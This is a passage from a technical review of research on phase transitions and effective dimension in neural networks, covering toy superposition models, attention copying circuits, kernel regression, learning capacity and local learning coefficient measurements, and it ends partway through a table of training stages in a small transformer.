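*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the formula on a network with 18 parameters. The network compresses six input numbers into two, then estimates the original six from those two. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions. In each example, one input has a random value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero.

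Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane. The network stores an input as a point along its arrow. To reconstruct each input, it measures how far the stored point lies in the direction of that input's arrow, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. Two inputs interfere if their arrows are less than 90° apart, because storing one also produces a positive signal for the other. Negative biases suppress some of this interference.

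Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. The pentagon represents five of the six inputs as arrows of equal length in evenly spaced directions. The hexagon represents all six, but its arrows are closer together and interfere more. When one input equals 1, the pentagon reconstructs it as 1.09 and wrongly outputs 0.14 for each of its two neighbours. The hexagon outputs 1.13 and 0.25.

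| Solution | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

For these solutions, λ is half the number of parameter combinations that the loss fixes. At the hexagon, the loss fixes 17 of the 18, since rotating the whole figure does not change the loss. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which frees three more parameters and leaves 14. The pentagon with a positive bias always outputs 1/12 for the ignored input, which is that input's average value.

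The pentagon and the hexagon differ by 0.02055 in loss and by 1.5 in λ, so the simple formula gives a threshold n* of about 445. Chen and colleagues added a term for the prior, which favours small weights. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so this term raises its free energy by about 2.75 relative to the pentagon's. The term is negligible at very large n, but here it raises the predicted n* by about a third, to 601.

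To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior at a range of n, using ten random datasets for each n, and classified every sample by its shape. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, in agreement with the prediction. However, the prediction leaves out the factor of ½ that the paper puts in front of the squared error in the model's likelihood. Including it would raise the predicted n* to about 1,320, so the match depends on which version the sampler used.

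The pentagon with a positive bias is never the most probable phase, although its loss is lower than the ordinary pentagon's. According to the formula, it overtakes the ordinary pentagon only at about 1,590 examples, long after the hexagon has overtaken both.

Chen and colleagues found similar agreement in smaller versions of the model. With five inputs, the posterior switched from a square to a pentagon. With four inputs, the square has zero loss, and it dominated the posterior at every n, as the theory predicts.

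The sampling is reliable only within a limited range of dataset sizes n. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples do not clearly belong to any polygon. At 4,000 examples, most sampling runs get stuck near their starting shape, usually the pentagon with a positive bias.

Gradient descent behaved differently from the posterior. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a square and others from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. At n = 1,000, the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some runs instead moved from the ordinary pentagon to one with a positive bias, which the formula makes about 30 times less probable.

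They suggest that the switch to the hexagon may be possible in training but very unlikely at any one step. They propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which says that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same move at some n. The converse need not hold, as the hexagon shows. Their calculations support the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw in this network but are inconclusive for two that would happen at very small n.

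### Jumps and continuous transitions

The switch from pentagon to hexagon is what physicists call a *first-order* transition, in which the favoured state jumps. In a *continuous* or *second-order* transition, the favoured state starts to change at a definite point but changes gradually. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with an *order parameter* m, a number that measures how much of a structure is present. The posterior favours the m with the lowest free energy.

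For a continuous transition, suppose the free energy is proportional to

½(1 − n/100)m² + ¼m⁴

and for a first-order transition, suppose it is proportional to

½(2 − n/100)m² − m⁴ + ½m⁶

In both cases, the favoured value of m is zero until n = 100.

| n | Favoured m, continuous transition | Favoured m, first-order transition |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 110 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
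| 150 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

In the continuous case, the minimum at m = 0 flattens as n approaches 100 and posterior samples spread out, so measuring their spread would reveal the transition in advance. In the first-order case, a second minimum appears near m = 0.8 at about 67 examples and deepens, becoming the lower of the two at n = 100. The minimum at zero is still well defined at that point and does not disappear until n = 200, so an optimiser that starts near zero could stay there long after the posterior has moved.

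Transitions are perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the posterior splits its probability between the two minima over a range of n, as in the example where n* is 4,170. Physicists call a change a *crossover*, rather than a transition, if it is fast but stays smooth even in an infinitely large system.

### A copying circuit in attention

Lavie and colleagues studied two versions of the same attention layer and found a jump, a continuous transition and a crossover as the amount of training data increased. An attention layer lets each position in a text collect information from other positions, giving more weight to some than to others. Their task isolates the first half of an *induction head*, a circuit in language models that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the circuit predicts "B". To make this possible, an earlier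 layer must copy each token's predecessor to the token's own position.

The network receives sequences of 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five. At each position it must output the previous token, except at the first position, where it must output the last token of the sequence. The network has one attention layer with one head and is trained on n sequences.

Lavie and colleagues derived the posterior over attention patterns by averaging over all the weights that produce the same pattern. The symmetry of the task let them describe a pattern with two order parameters. One measures *pooling*, in which every position attends equally to the whole sequence, and the other measures *copying*, in which every position attends only to the previous token. The prior favours weak attention, the data favour whichever pattern predicts the labels, and the balance shifts as n grows.

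The paper compares two kinds of attention. *Softmax attention*, the usual kind in language models, converts a position's scores into positive shares that add up to one. *Linear attention* uses the scores directly, so it can also give every position zero weight.

| n | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Contributes nothing | Attends equally to all tokens, its default |
| 100 | Attends equally to all tokens | Unchanged |
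| 300 | Begins to favour the previous token | Jumps to copying, and the loss drops abruptly |
| 800 | Copies the previous token | Copies the previous token |

In linear attention, pooling begins in a continuous transition. Pooling gives the network the frequency of each token in the sequence, which slightly improves its predictions. In theory, the transition occurs at about 23 sequences. The paper reports an experimental value of about 100, but it also reports that the attention pattern departs from zero at around 20. The experiments tested 20, 60 and 100 sequences, which are too far apart to locate the transition precisely.

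In the theory, the move from pooling to copying in linear attention is a gradual crossover centred on about 322 sequences. The simplified free energy is unchanged when both order parameters switch sign, but the posterior must settle on one sign when pooling begins. Because this already breaks the symmetry, copying can grow out of the existing pattern without another sharp transition.

Softmax attention jumps to copying because a small shift towards it improves the predictions by less than it increases the prior's penalty. With equal attention, each token receives 4%. Raising the previous token's share to 20%, 50% or 80% requires its score to exceed the others by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 respectively. The prior penalises the square of this lead, which is 3, 10 or 21. At small shares, the benefit to the predictions grows roughly with the square of the share, faster than the penalty. The free energy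 therefore has one minimum near equal attention and another at strong copying, with a barrier between them. At about 300 sequences, the copying minimum becomes deeper.

The theory also predicts how the thresholds grow with sequence length L and vocabulary size V. In linear attention, pooling begins at an n that grows roughly as V², and copying begins at an n that grows as L^(3/2)·V^(1/2). In softmax attention, copying begins at an n that grows as L(log L)². Softmax attention should therefore need far fewer examples than linear attention to learn copying when sequences are very long, although the two thresholds are almost the same at L = 25. Lavie and colleagues varied L and V separately, and the measured thresholds followed the predicted curves.

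To check the theory against real networks, they trained ten models at each of 14 values of n from 1 to 800, first with Adam and then with Langevin sampling to approximate the posterior. The order parameters from both methods closely matched the predictions. The main deviation was in linear attention between 300 and 600 sequences, where the sampled patterns fluctuated and included components other than pooling and copying, although those two still accounted for more than 80% of the attention pattern.

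The comparison is less independent than it looks, because every sampling run started from the weights that Adam had found. In principle, the result of a long enough run does not depend on its starting point. But near a first-order transition, a sampler can stay in the wrong minimum for a very long time, so the sampling is weak evidence that the posterior itself switches at 300. In linear attention, some Adam runs also got stuck at a higher loss. Lavie and colleagues excluded these from the Adam results based on their loss, without looking at the order parameters.

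For softmax attention, every Adam run reached the solution the theory predicts, whereas gradient descent never made the predicted switch in the hexagon case. The copying network was also 10,000 units wide and had only one useful pattern to learn, which may have made its better solution easier to reach.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax jump has "no precursor signal" and that its onset cannot be predicted from observable quantities, whereas growing fluctuations precede the continuous transition in linear attention. In an appendix, they say more cautiously that the order parameter need not give a smooth warning. The cautious version is better supported. In their theory, the copying minimum exists before it becomes favoured, so someone who knew about it could in principle measure its free energy in advance. The experiments recorded the loss and the attention patterns but did not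 search for other signals.

The calculation also averages over all possible training sets instead of using a particular one. This approximation is accurate only when regularisation is strong, and it leaves out the chance differences between datasets that would blur the threshold. As a next step, Lavie and colleagues suggest a two-layer network in which the copying layer feeds a complete induction head, because the second layer might change the type of transition.

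### Features learned in groups

Thresholds in n can also appear when no phases compete. *Kernel ridge regression* predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. It is equivalent to ridge regression on a very large set of fixed features. If the similarity depends only on the angle between two inputs, the features are polynomials, which fall into groups by degree (linear features, quadratic features such as x₁x₂, and so on).

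With d input dimensions, there are about d^k/k! features of degree k. Features of the same degree have the same prior variance, so they become learnable at about the same sample size n. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (Hu and Lu, 2022) describes this as a sequence of stages. When n is much larger than d^(k−1) but much smaller than d^k, the model learns only the parts of the target with degree below k.

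| Degree | Features when d = 100 | Features when d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 167,000 | 167 million |

Learning a group of features takes roughly as many examples as the group has features. With 100 input dimensions, the model therefore learns the linear part of the target at around 100 examples, the quadratic part at around 5,000 and the cubic part at around 167,000.

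Hu and Lu derived exact formulas for the transitions between these stages, where n is of the same order as d^K for some degree K. The simplest case has almost no regularisation, and neither the kernel nor the target has any terms above degree K. The fraction of the degree-K part that the model has not yet learned is then

max(1 − n/(d^K/K!), 0)

For the quadratic part with d = 100, this fraction is 0.75 at 1,250 examples, 0.5 at 2,500 and zero from 5,000 onwards. The learning is gradual and looks like a sudden step only when n is plotted on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude.

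In the same model, a count of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff would jump. If the prior gives each degree the same total variance and the noise is of similar size, all 5,000 quadratic directions reach the cutoff together, and the count goes from 100 to 5,100. Each direction's contribution to MacKay's γ grows smoothly over the same range. A sudden rise in a measured dimension can therefore come from the cutoff, even when learning is gradual.

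The test error can rise as n approaches a threshold, because when there are nearly as many examples as features, the model can fit the noise only by using very large coefficients. In the simplest case, with 5,000 features, noise with variance σ² adds 9σ² to the test error at 4,500 examples but only σ² at 10,000. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) derives the whole learning curve across successive degrees, which can peak near each d^k/k!. Higher-degree terms in the kernel act as regularisation and can make these peaks much smaller. The formula also matched simulations with convolutional kernels, which compare images patch by patch.

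These results are rigorous, but they assume fixed features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Hu and Lu's target depends on only one direction in the input space. When d = 100, 100 numbers are enough to specify that direction, but the kernel still needs about 5,000 examples to learn the target's quadratic part because it cannot single out the relevant direction. A neural network can change its features during training, so these values of n may not apply to it.

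### Features learned one at a time

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies a model that learns its features. A *teacher* network with one hidden layer generates the data, and a *student* network tries to recover the teacher's hidden units from noisy outputs. Each teacher unit responds to one direction in the input space, and the units differ in how strongly they affect the output. In the main case, the strength vᵢ of unit i falls as i^(−β).

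With d input dimensions, an ideal Bayesian student can recover unit i only if

(n/d)·vᵢ²/(Δ + ε) > a fixed threshold

where Δ is the variance of the noise and ε is the student's current error. The units that the student has not yet learned contribute to ε, so they act as extra noise and make every other unit harder to find. When n passes the threshold for a unit, the similarity between the student's unit and the teacher's jumps from zero to a positive value.

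If β = 1, the strength squared falls as 1/i². If we ignore changes in ε, learning the second unit takes four times as many examples as learning the first, and learning the tenth takes 100 times as many. The number of learned units, k_c, grows roughly as √(n/d), so quadrupling the data doubles it. Each learned unit has d weights to estimate, and the student's error is proportional to k_c·d/n. This has the same form as the excess loss of λ/n in singular learning theory, with a λ that grows as the student learns more units. Although each unit appears in a jump, the total error falls roughly as 1/√n until the student has learned them all, and as 1/n after that.

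The jumps depend on the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its input. They occur for functions like tanh, an S-shaped curve. In a simpler version of the problem with a single unit, a ReLU has no threshold, and the absolute value has a continuous transition. In both this model and the attention model, a small change to one component of the network changes the type of transition.

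Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is not a proof, and their sampling tests only part of it. The sampler started with the learnable units set to the teacher's values, so it confirmed the predicted errors and similarities but not the number of units the student can learn. Students trained with Adam followed the predicted rates when their width was close to k_c, except that they never learned roughly 5% of the weakest units. Wider students did worse because they also fitted noise.

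### Applying the thresholds to large networks

These models show that a structure can appear at a threshold amount of data, and that researchers can sometimes calculate the threshold from the task, the network and the prior. It doesn't follow that large networks learn this way, because every calculation relied on a simplification that doesn't hold for real training data, such as random tokens, inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a known list of possible solutions.

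The list of solutions is the hardest to replace, because the phase-competition formula requires the loss and the learning coefficient of a phase that the network has not yet entered. Chen and colleagues could derive these for polygons, but nobody has a similar list for a language model. The estimates would also need to be accurate. In the example with an n* of 4,170, a 20% error in the difference in λ would put the threshold anywhere from about 3,230 to 5,130, even if the losses were known exactly.

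*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) describes an easier calculation that gives a minimum n instead of an exact threshold. It starts from the probability that a random network drawn from the prior resembles the target function. The posterior can favour such networks only once there is enough data to outweigh their low prior probability, so the minimum n is proportional to the negative logarithm of that probability. The minimum would double if the probability were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 10⁻²⁰. Learning may still need much more data than the minimum.

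In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate theory in which two-layer networks abruptly align with the target function. It roughly predicted the amount of data at which this happened but substantially underestimated how much the networks' predictions then improved. The theory had left out a feedback effect, in which a network comes to rely more on the relevant inputs once it begins to use them. Adding this effect made the predicted learning curves agree with those of networks trained by Langevin sampling.

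A threshold derived exactly for the posterior may still differ from the threshold for training. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses separate thresholds for algorithms that must finish in a reasonable time, which may need more data than an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Nguyen and Barbier expect such a gap in their own model, which could explain why their Adam-trained students missed the weakest units. The training procedure itself, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, could also explain this, and they could not distinguish between the two explanations in their experiments.

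## Experiments that vary the size of the training set

For most real networks, nobody can list the possible solutions and calculate which of them a given amount of data will favour, so researchers have to train the same network on many different amounts of data and measure what changes. This takes a lot of compute, and few have done it. The largest such study, *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023), trained about 35,000 networks to measure the learning capacity C(n), which is n² times the rate at which test loss falls as the number of training examples, n, grows.

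### From test loss to learning capacity

The image experiments used 14 training-set sizes from 200 to 50,000. At each size, four random samples of the data were each divided into five parts. Networks were trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, with each part serving once as the test set. Each split used five random initialisations, so every point on the curve is an average over 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 networks.

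The capacity depends on the slope of the loss, which is much harder to measure than the loss. If the test loss is 0.55 at 40,000 images and 0.53 at 50,000, the capacity around 45,000 is about 4,050, but an error of 0.01 in either loss would change it by half. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari therefore fitted a smooth curve to the losses and calculated the slope from the curve.

They tried two kinds of curve. One was a seventh-degree polynomial, with the constraints that the loss must fall with n and the capacity must rise. The other assumed that the capacity follows an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

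C(n) = a / (1 + e^(b − c log n))

This rises from zero to a maximum of a. Integrating it gives a formula for the loss, and they chose the values of a, b and c that best fit the measured losses. The two methods gave similar capacities.

### Capacities far below the number of weights

The table gives the results at the largest n. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks had to classify each digit as odd or even. For WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they had to predict the next word.

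| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 hidden neurons | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet (convolutional) | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| RNN (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
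| LSTM (recurrent) | WikiText-2 | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

At 50,000 images, AllCNN has a capacity C of 4,571, so doubling the data to 100,000 images would lower its test loss by roughly 0.05. C is 1.7% of the number of weights. In a regular model, C tends to half the number of weights, so it is fairer to compare 2C with the number of weights, which gives 3.5%.

The percentages for text are less certain, because the capacity depends on how examples are counted. The paper gives n as 2 million for WikiText-2, which is roughly its number of tokens, but describes varying n in rows of text, up to 40,000. The LSTM's capacity would imply that doubling the text lowers the loss per token by only about 0.004 if n were 2 million, but by about 0.2 if n were 40,000, which is much more plausible for a network whose loss is still 4.86. The calculation therefore seems to combine a loss per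 token with a count of rows. If each row has about 50 tokens, counting tokens throughout would raise the LSTM's capacity to about 740,000, or 5% of its weights instead of 0.1%.

The clearest result comes from synthetic data, where Chen, Chang and Chaudhari could control the task's difficulty. The inputs had 200 dimensions, and the variance fell by a factor of e^κ from each dimension to the next. At κ = 0.1, each dimension has about 10% less variance than the one before, which means that many dimensions matter. At κ = 10, the second dimension has about 22,000 times less variance than the first, so the inputs are almost one-dimensional. The labels came from a fixed random network.

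| κ | Learning capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,117 ± 221 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 870 ± 338 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 112 ± 39 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 70 ± 19 | 0.05 |

Every row has the same n and a network with 78,902 weights, yet the capacity differed by a factor of 16. The number of directions fixed by the data therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. Part of the difference may only reflect how much further the loss could fall, since a loss close to its minimum cannot fall steeply.

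### How much of the growth comes from the fit

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari report that the capacity rises with n and is flat at both ends of the range. They call this *freezing*, after a similar effect in the heat capacity of materials. At small n, different networks trained on the same data had the same capacity. At large n, the capacities of most networks levelled off at different values, while those of AllCNN and the LSTM were still rising.

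The choice of fitted curves partly guarantees this pattern. The constraints on the polynomial prevent the fitted capacity from falling. The sigmoid always starts near zero and eventually levels off, so all networks have similar fitted capacities at small n and reach a plateau at some larger n. It cannot represent a capacity that keeps growing as a power of n, which the scaling laws of language models imply. The losses still determine where the plateau is, including whether it lies beyond the largest n tested.

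An experiment with random forests is better evidence that the plateaus are real. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the data into groups called leaves. The forest's capacity levelled off when Chen, Chang and Chaudhari limited each of the 1,000 trees to 100 leaves, but it was still rising at the largest n when the trees could have as many leaves as they needed. Their method can therefore distinguish a model that has reached the limit of its flexibility from one that has not.

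They also estimated the capacity without fitting a curve. They ran a Langevin sampler, like the one used for the local learning coefficient (LLC), while gradually adding data, and calculated the capacity from the differences between successive losses. The capacity was again flat at both ends on MNIST, but it did not level off at large n on CIFAR-10. However, the losses were noisy, and the capacities were much higher than those from ordinary training. The method also replaced the loss −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The two are close only when p is near 1; for p = 0.1, they are 2.3 and 0.9.

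The number of training steps also grew with n. Each image network made 200 passes through its data in batches of 64, so it took roughly 500 steps at the smallest n and 125,000 at the largest. Some of the fall in test loss may therefore come from longer training. It is also unclear how closely the result should match the learning coefficient λ, because the theory concerns predictions averaged over the posterior, while this experiment averaged the losses of separately trained networks.

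### Choosing between networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari propose choosing between networks by their capacity, on the grounds that a lower capacity goes with a lower test loss at the same n. They tested this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the expected order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Averaged over n, τ was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2. The expected order therefore held for about 70%, 61% and 49% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

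The first two correlations are weak, although the paper describes them as good. At the largest n, the ranking also fails on CIFAR-10, where Wide-ResNet has both the higher capacity and the lower test loss. On MNIST, the two networks are in the expected order, but their error bars overlap.

Even a strong correlation would be less informative than it looks, because the capacity is calculated from the test loss. If the loss follows E + B·n^(−a), then C equals a × n × (test loss − E), so networks with the same a and E must rank the same by capacity as by test loss. Maddox and colleagues' Hessian count used only the training data, so its agreement with test loss was a more demanding test. Anyone who has measured the capacity already has the test losses and could use them to choose a network. The capacity is more useful for estimating how much more data would help.

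The same problem affects the paper's claim about double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari trained fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden neurons per layer on MNIST. At n = 50,000, the test loss showed double descent when they plotted it against the number of weights, but not when they plotted it against the capacity.

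At the five smaller values of n, from 200 to 10,000, test loss rose with capacity, and the slope was statistically significant. At 50,000, the size used to show the double descent, the slope was not significant, so the result there does not establish that the capacity orders the networks correctly.

### A count from PAC-Bayes theory

The study also measured a second kind of effective dimension across n, based on the Hessian. It comes from *PAC-Bayes theory*, which limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The theory applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

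test error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q, P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

Here P is a prior chosen before seeing the data, and KL(Q, P) measures how far Q is from P. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a KL of 5,000 nats adds 0.22 to the bound. A KL of 100,000 nats adds 1, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, used Gaussians for both P and Q. In a flat direction, Q can be as wide as the prior without raising the training error, so the direction adds almost nothing to the KL. In a steep direction, Q has to be narrow. Their effective dimension, the *PAC-Bayes count*, is the number of Hessian eigenvalues h for which

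|h| ≥ α / (2(n − 1))

where α is the precision of the prior. With the best choice of Q, a direction exactly at this threshold adds about 0.1 nats to the KL, and one with 100 times the curvature adds 1.8.

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the hard eigenvalue count, so it rises with n even if the weights stay the same. How fast it rises depends on the spectrum. Yang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues, like those of the input data, dropped sharply at first and were then spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a huge range. For example, if each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, ten times as much data adds about 230 directions.

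For a fully connected network with about 0.8 million parameters, Yang and colleagues obtained an effective dimension of about 2,500, or 0.3% of the number of parameters. They measured this at only one training set size, so it is not evidence that the effective dimension grows with more data. They also calculated an upper bound of 32% on the test error of an MNIST network with 600 hidden neurons. Such networks actually have test errors of a few per cent, but most bounds for neural networks exceed 100%.

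Chen, Chang and Chaudhari repeated the count with training sets of different sizes for two of their MNIST networks and compared it with the learning capacity. The two measures were of the same order of magnitude. Their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network, but only 0.2 and not statistically significant for LeNet.

The first correlation is weaker support than it appears, because any two quantities that rise steadily with n have a rank correlation of 1. The second correlation, 0.2, is more informative. The fit forces the capacity to rise with n, so a correlation this low suggests that LeNet's PAC-Bayes count did not rise steadily. One possible reason is that a new α was chosen for each bound, which can lower the count as n grows. The calculation also used an approximate Hessian that ignores interactions between layers. The PAC-Bayes count therefore grew steadily with n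 in one network but showed no clear growth in the other.

When the training set is small, some of the growth in effective dimension may occur simply because the limit on the number of nonzero eigenvalues rises with each added example. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains that, in a common approximation, this number cannot exceed the number of training examples times the number of outputs. A network with two outputs and 200 training images therefore has at most 400 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights it has.

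The same limit applies when researchers estimate a Fisher matrix from a sample of the data. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) points out that the true Fisher matrix depends on the training data only through the trained weights. The number of samples used to estimate the matrix is separate from n, and raising that number can reveal more nonzero eigenvalues in the same network. The paper used 1,500 samples for a CIFAR-10 network and found that the distribution of eigenvalues stabilized as the number of samples increased. An experiment that uses each training set both to train the network and to estimate the matrix changes n and the number of estimation samples together.

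### Local effective dimension

In *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) adapted the Fisher covering dimension to describe a trained network. Their *local effective dimension* uses the Fisher matrix near the trained weights instead of averaging over all possible weights. The formula is otherwise the same as in their study of quantum networks, including the constant γ (at most 1) that multiplies the number of data points, n. With n = 60,000 and γ = 1, a normalised eigenvalue of 1 counts as one dimension, and an eigenvalue of 0.001 counts as 0.09 of a dimension.

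The first experiment used larger and larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, the test error fell, and the local effective dimension became a smaller share of the parameter count. On CIFAR-10, the absolute dimension nevertheless rose at least fourfold. The largest network there had about 10 million parameters and a dimension of about 2.2 million, or 22%. The smallest had 500,000 parameters, so its dimension cannot have been much above 500,000.

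The second experiment replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Both the effective dimension and the test error rose with the proportion of random labels. The images, the architecture and n stayed the same, so the finer resolution of a larger dataset cannot explain the rise in dimension. It must come from a change of solution, meaning that training reached different weights. Training stopped when the network fitted all the labels or after 600 passes through the data, so networks with more random labels may also have trained for longer.

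Abbas and colleagues did not vary the amount of data in either experiment. They entered n = 60,000 into the formula every time, even for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. They did vary n when they evaluated a theoretical bound for an MNIST network with about 100,000 parameters and γ = 0.003.

| n in the formula | Local effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 23,474 |
| 1 million | 25,285 |
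| 2 million | 27,594 |
| 5 million | 31,106 |
| 10 million | 33,933 |

MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the network cannot have trained on these amounts of data. The dimension rose by 45% only because a larger n makes the formula count weaker directions, so the increase does not show what the network would have learned from 10 million images.

### The same amount of data, organised differently

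The random-label experiment suggests that the content of a dataset matters as well as its size. Bae and Jeong (2026) studied this in more detail in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, with n fixed at 512. They scattered points over a square, gave half of them one label and half the other, and varied the arrangement from large regions of a single label to a thorough mix of the two. They measured complexity by how often nearby points had different labels, scaled so that random mixing gives 1.

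They trained networks with 2,545 parameters until every point was classified correctly, and estimated the *local entropy*, which measures the low-loss volume at a given distance from the trained weights. The sampler weighted each setting of the parameters by e^(−100 × loss), which corresponds to an LLC measurement with nβ = 100.

Close to the trained weights, the low-loss volume shrank faster for more complex datasets. Farther away, it shrank at a similar, slow rate for all datasets. When the weights had changed by about 1 each on average, the sampled networks correctly classified about 93% of the training points for simple datasets but 60% for the most complex.

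Real images showed the same tendency. At the same distance, networks trained to distinguish 0 from 1 in MNIST were still 98% accurate, compared with 89% for those trained to distinguish 4 from 9, which look more alike. Randomly flipping labels also made the volume shrink faster, but at high noise levels the volume began to expand again at intermediate distances, which it did not do for the pairs of digits. Experiments with random labels, including Abbas and colleagues', may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when natural data become harder.

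Bae and Jeong also show that the curvature at the trained weights cannot explain these results. If the loss were quadratic, the rate at which the volume shrinks, divided by the distance, would stay constant or fall as the distance increases. In the experiments, this ratio rose and then fell. A Hessian count would therefore miss part of the difference between simple and complex datasets.

The study measures local entropy, which is a volume rather than a dimension, and it keeps n fixed, so it cannot measure growth. It still implies that an experiment on growth has to keep the type of data the same as the amount increases. The safest way is to draw random subsets from a single collection. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari did this for images, but for WikiText-2 they took the first n rows, so their larger text datasets also covered different articles.

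### The missing measurement

The most useful experiment would be to retrain a network on many different amounts of data and measure the LLC each time. Unlike the learning capacity, the LLC describes a particular set of weights, and the experimenter can choose the resolution separately from the training data. A search of the literature found no such experiment.

The closest experiments were designed to test the estimator. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, using 100,000 examples for the smaller size classes and a million for the larger ones, so the number of examples changed only when the size of the network did. Furman and Lau varied the number of examples for a small ReLU network, but only to compare two samplers. They found that the speed advantage of the sampler using small batches grew with the size of the dataset.

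A proper experiment would measure the effective dimension of every trained network at several values of nβ, the product that sets the resolution of the measurement. The invented numbers below illustrate why.

| Network | LLC at nβ = 145 | LLC at nβ = 8,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,000 examples | 20 | 30 |
| Trained on 100,000 examples | 35 | 50 |

Each row shows the effect of a finer resolution on the same weights, and each column shows the effect of a different solution at the same resolution. The usual setting of β = 1/log n gives an nβ of about 145 for 1,000 examples and 8,700 for 100,000. An experimenter who used it would measure only the 20 and the 50, and could not tell how much of the rise came from the finer resolution and how much from the different solution.

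The main difficulty is deciding which data to calculate the loss on. If the experimenter measures each network on its own training set, an estimate at high nβ will reflect the chance features of a small sample as well as the structure of the task. If all the networks are measured on one large dataset, those trained on few examples will not be at a minimum of the loss, and their estimates may be negative. The six-input model of superposition would be a good place to start because the learning coefficients of its main solutions are already known, so the experimenter could check whether the estimator detects a change from the pentagon solution to the hexagon.

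## The learning coefficient tracked during training

Researchers have tracked the LLC during single training runs more often than they have varied n. They save the weights at intervals as *checkpoints*, run the same Langevin sampler around each one, and plot the estimates against the training step.

Along such a curve, n grows with every step in one-pass training but stays constant when the network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset. In both cases, experimenters usually keep the sampler's nβ the same at every checkpoint, so a rise in the curve comes from a change in the solution, not in the resolution.

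A drift in the scale of the weights can move the curve even when the network's behaviour stays the same, though. The two-weight network, for example, has the same outputs and a true LLC of 0.5 at both u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1. With nβ = 21.7 and a localisation strength of 100, as used in a language-model experiment, a perfect sampler would give roughly 0.15 at the first pair of weights and 0.48 at the second. The first estimate is lower because the strong pull towards the starting weights reduces the contribution of directions with low curvature.

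### Stages in a small language model

Those settings come from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024, final version 2025), by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues. They trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters and two attention layers of eight heads each, without the feed-forward layers that larger language models have. They used a single pass through about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each. The learning rate was constant, so the checkpoint at step 25,000 is exactly the model that one pass over half the data would have produced.

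Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | To use positions and predict common sequences of three or four tokens |
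| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | To attend to the previous token |
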